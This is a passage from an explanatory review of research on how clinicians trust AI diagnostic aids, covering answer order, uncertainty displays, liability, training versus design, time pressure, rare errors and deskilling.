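A simple workflow change is to have clinicians record their own opinion before they see the output. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first, and deferred especially strongly when it came with an explanation written by a language model.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 70 American physicians received written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians using only conventional resources scored 75% on average. Those who saw the AI's analysis before giving their own scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9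 points higher.

But the AI alone scored about 87%, and when a model is that accurate, anything that makes physicians defer to it will tend to raise their scores. The trial therefore provides little evidence on whether forming a judgement first protects physicians when the model is wrong. To find out, researchers would have to report results separately for the cases the AI got wrong. The only hint is that in the group that answered first, seeing the AI's analysis improved the diagnosis or next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

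Everett and colleagues also found a flaw in having physicians answer before the AI, the order that is supposed to be safer. Physicians who answered first gave their answers to the AI along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first, so the physicians were partly getting their own opinion back. Software can avoid this by running the model on the case alone and showing its answer only after the physician has committed to one.

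*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) gives a better idea of how well clinicians can tell correct AI recommendations from incorrect ones when they answer first. Ear specialists and residents diagnosed images, saw an AI model's recommendation and then gave a final answer. Their first diagnosis differed from the model's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the model's recommendation in 395 of these, and it was correct in 379. They rejected it in the other 104, and their final diagnosis was correct in 33.

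These counts show that when the model contradicted the clinicians, they followed at least 84% of its correct recommendations and rejected at least 67% of its wrong ones. They distinguished well between good and bad advice, and the study does not attribute this to any special training. Answering before they saw the model's advice may not be the reason either, because everyone did so and there was no comparison group. Overall, the clinicians corrected 384 errors and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses. The model had agreed with their first answer in 33 of those 46 cases, so wrong advice can't explain most of the losses.

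### Showing how reliable an output is

A display of uncertainty tries to tell users when to check. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 successor to their first trial. The 72 physicians again had AI training and six cases, this time with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them deliberately wrong. Half of the physicians also saw two cues:

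- a statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set general expectations
- an accuracy rating for the particular recommendation, with a red, amber or green light, averaged from the judgements of three language models from different families.

Physicians who saw the two cues, a general accuracy figure and a rating for each recommendation, scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups had AI training, so the cues added a benefit beyond it. The study did not test the cues separately, but the ratings probably mattered more, because physicians can't use a general accuracy figure to identify the three wrong recommendations.

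The published average combines correct and wrong recommendations, which affects what a hospital should expect. Suppose the cues made physicians doubt some correct recommendations, and they lost 5 points on those cases. The cues must then have added about 20 points on the wrong ones to produce the average gain of 7.6. They would then do more harm than good wherever fewer than about one recommendation in five is wrong. If the cues caused no loss on correct recommendations, they would help at any error rate.

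The test may also have been easier than ordinary use. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, and a second language model can probably spot an inserted error more easily than one ChatGPT makes naturally. Models learn from much the same text, so they are likely to share some mistakes. When both models make the same mistake, the light would be green, giving the physician a new reason to accept a wrong answer.

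### Should clinicians have to compensate for the tool?

Some researchers object to the emphasis on training. Zhu and colleagues cite an argument by Hussain and colleagues that clinicians become "liability sinks" when they are held responsible for AI errors they can neither understand nor prevent. Training can make this worse. Suppose a manufacturer knows that its tool fails on a certain kind of recording and adds a slide about this to the training. If the tool then harms a patient, the hospital will have a record that the doctor saw the slide, and the doctor will be blamed for a fault in the tool that they couldn't fix.

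This argument is convincing for faults that software can detect, such as a sepsis score calculated before the blood count is back. The experiments also give some support to design, because practice with failures reduced errors but did not eliminate them, and physicians with 20 hours of training still did much worse when the advice was wrong.

Clinicians need to know a tool's predictive value and limits however good its interface is. Even with a perfect screen, about six in seven flags from Viz HCM would be false, and the doctor has to explain that to a worried patient. The software also can't use a family history it never receives. Design changes can even give clinicians more to learn. If software withholds unreliable predictions, as in the follow-up by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians have to know that a missing prediction does not rule out the disease.

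Both sides are right about different faults. For each item in the training, the manufacturer should have to explain why the software can't deal with the problem itself. "A flag means about a 1 in 7 chance of disease" would pass this test, but "Do not use on patients with a pacemaker" often would not, because the software could look for a pacemaker in the record or on the tracing.

The evidence doesn't show how much training and better design each contribute to appropriate trust. None of the 2026 studies above randomised clinicians to training or no training, or to training or a better design. Only Zhu and colleagues and the Romanian study used a tool already in use in hospitals, and neither reported users' responses to correct and wrong outputs separately. A hospital group could run such a trial when it introduces a tool, by randomly assigning clinics to training, an improved display or both.

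### Time pressure, rare errors and fading skills

The effects of training seen in an experiment may not last on a ward. In the spacecraft experiments, students faced the critical failures within hours of their practice. After the South Korean lessons on probability described earlier, scores in the better group fell from 87% to 72% within a month, which gives some idea of the likely loss. Habits of checking may last longer than the ability to do a calculation, but finding out would require testing clinicians again some months later.

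Clinicians at work also have less time. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) cites reviews that found automation bias is more common when people have to decide quickly. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial had an average of 12.5 minutes for each written case. At Penda Health, the median visit without the assistant lasted 13.0 minutes, including talking to the patient, examining them and writing the notes. Wrong advice may therefore mislead an even larger share of trained physicians in a clinic than it did in the trial.

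Doctors can't learn about some errors from experience because the errors are too rare. At a prevalence of 0.2%, Viz HCM misses about one case of HCM for every 1,600 patients tested. A doctor who orders 100 ECGs a year would encounter a missed case about every 16 years, and might never find out. A hospital that wants its doctors to stay alert to missed cases has to show them examples, for instance by including one in a short exercise every few months.

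Clinicians may keep trusting a useless AI tool even when it errs often and they get immediate feedback. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) showed physicians 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An "AI" had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered, but they generally went on trusting the labels. In a second experiment, physicians also failed to notice that the drug had no effect on anyone.

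An AI tool's labels could seem right to a physician even when they are wrong. Suppose 70% of patients recover with a drug and 20% without it, whether or not the AI labels them highly sensitive to it. If the physician gives the drug to 80% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 50% of the others, 60% of the first group will recover (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20%) and 45% of the second. The physician sees more recoveries in the first group, but only because more of its members got the drug. To discover the error, the physician would have to compare the two groups separately for treated and untreated patients. Few people do this from memory, so the hospital should do it from its records and report the results to physicians.

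Clinicians may also lose the skill they need to recognise a wrong output. Van Zyl describes a study of doctors who performed colonoscopies with an AI that detects precancerous growths. After they had used it extensively, the share of *unassisted* colonoscopies in which they found such a growth fell from 28% to 22%. Van Zyl calls this a 6% decline, but it is a drop of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. Other changes over the same period may have contributed. If the AI was responsible, refresher courses on its limits would not restore the lost skill, and the doctors would also need regular practice without the tool.
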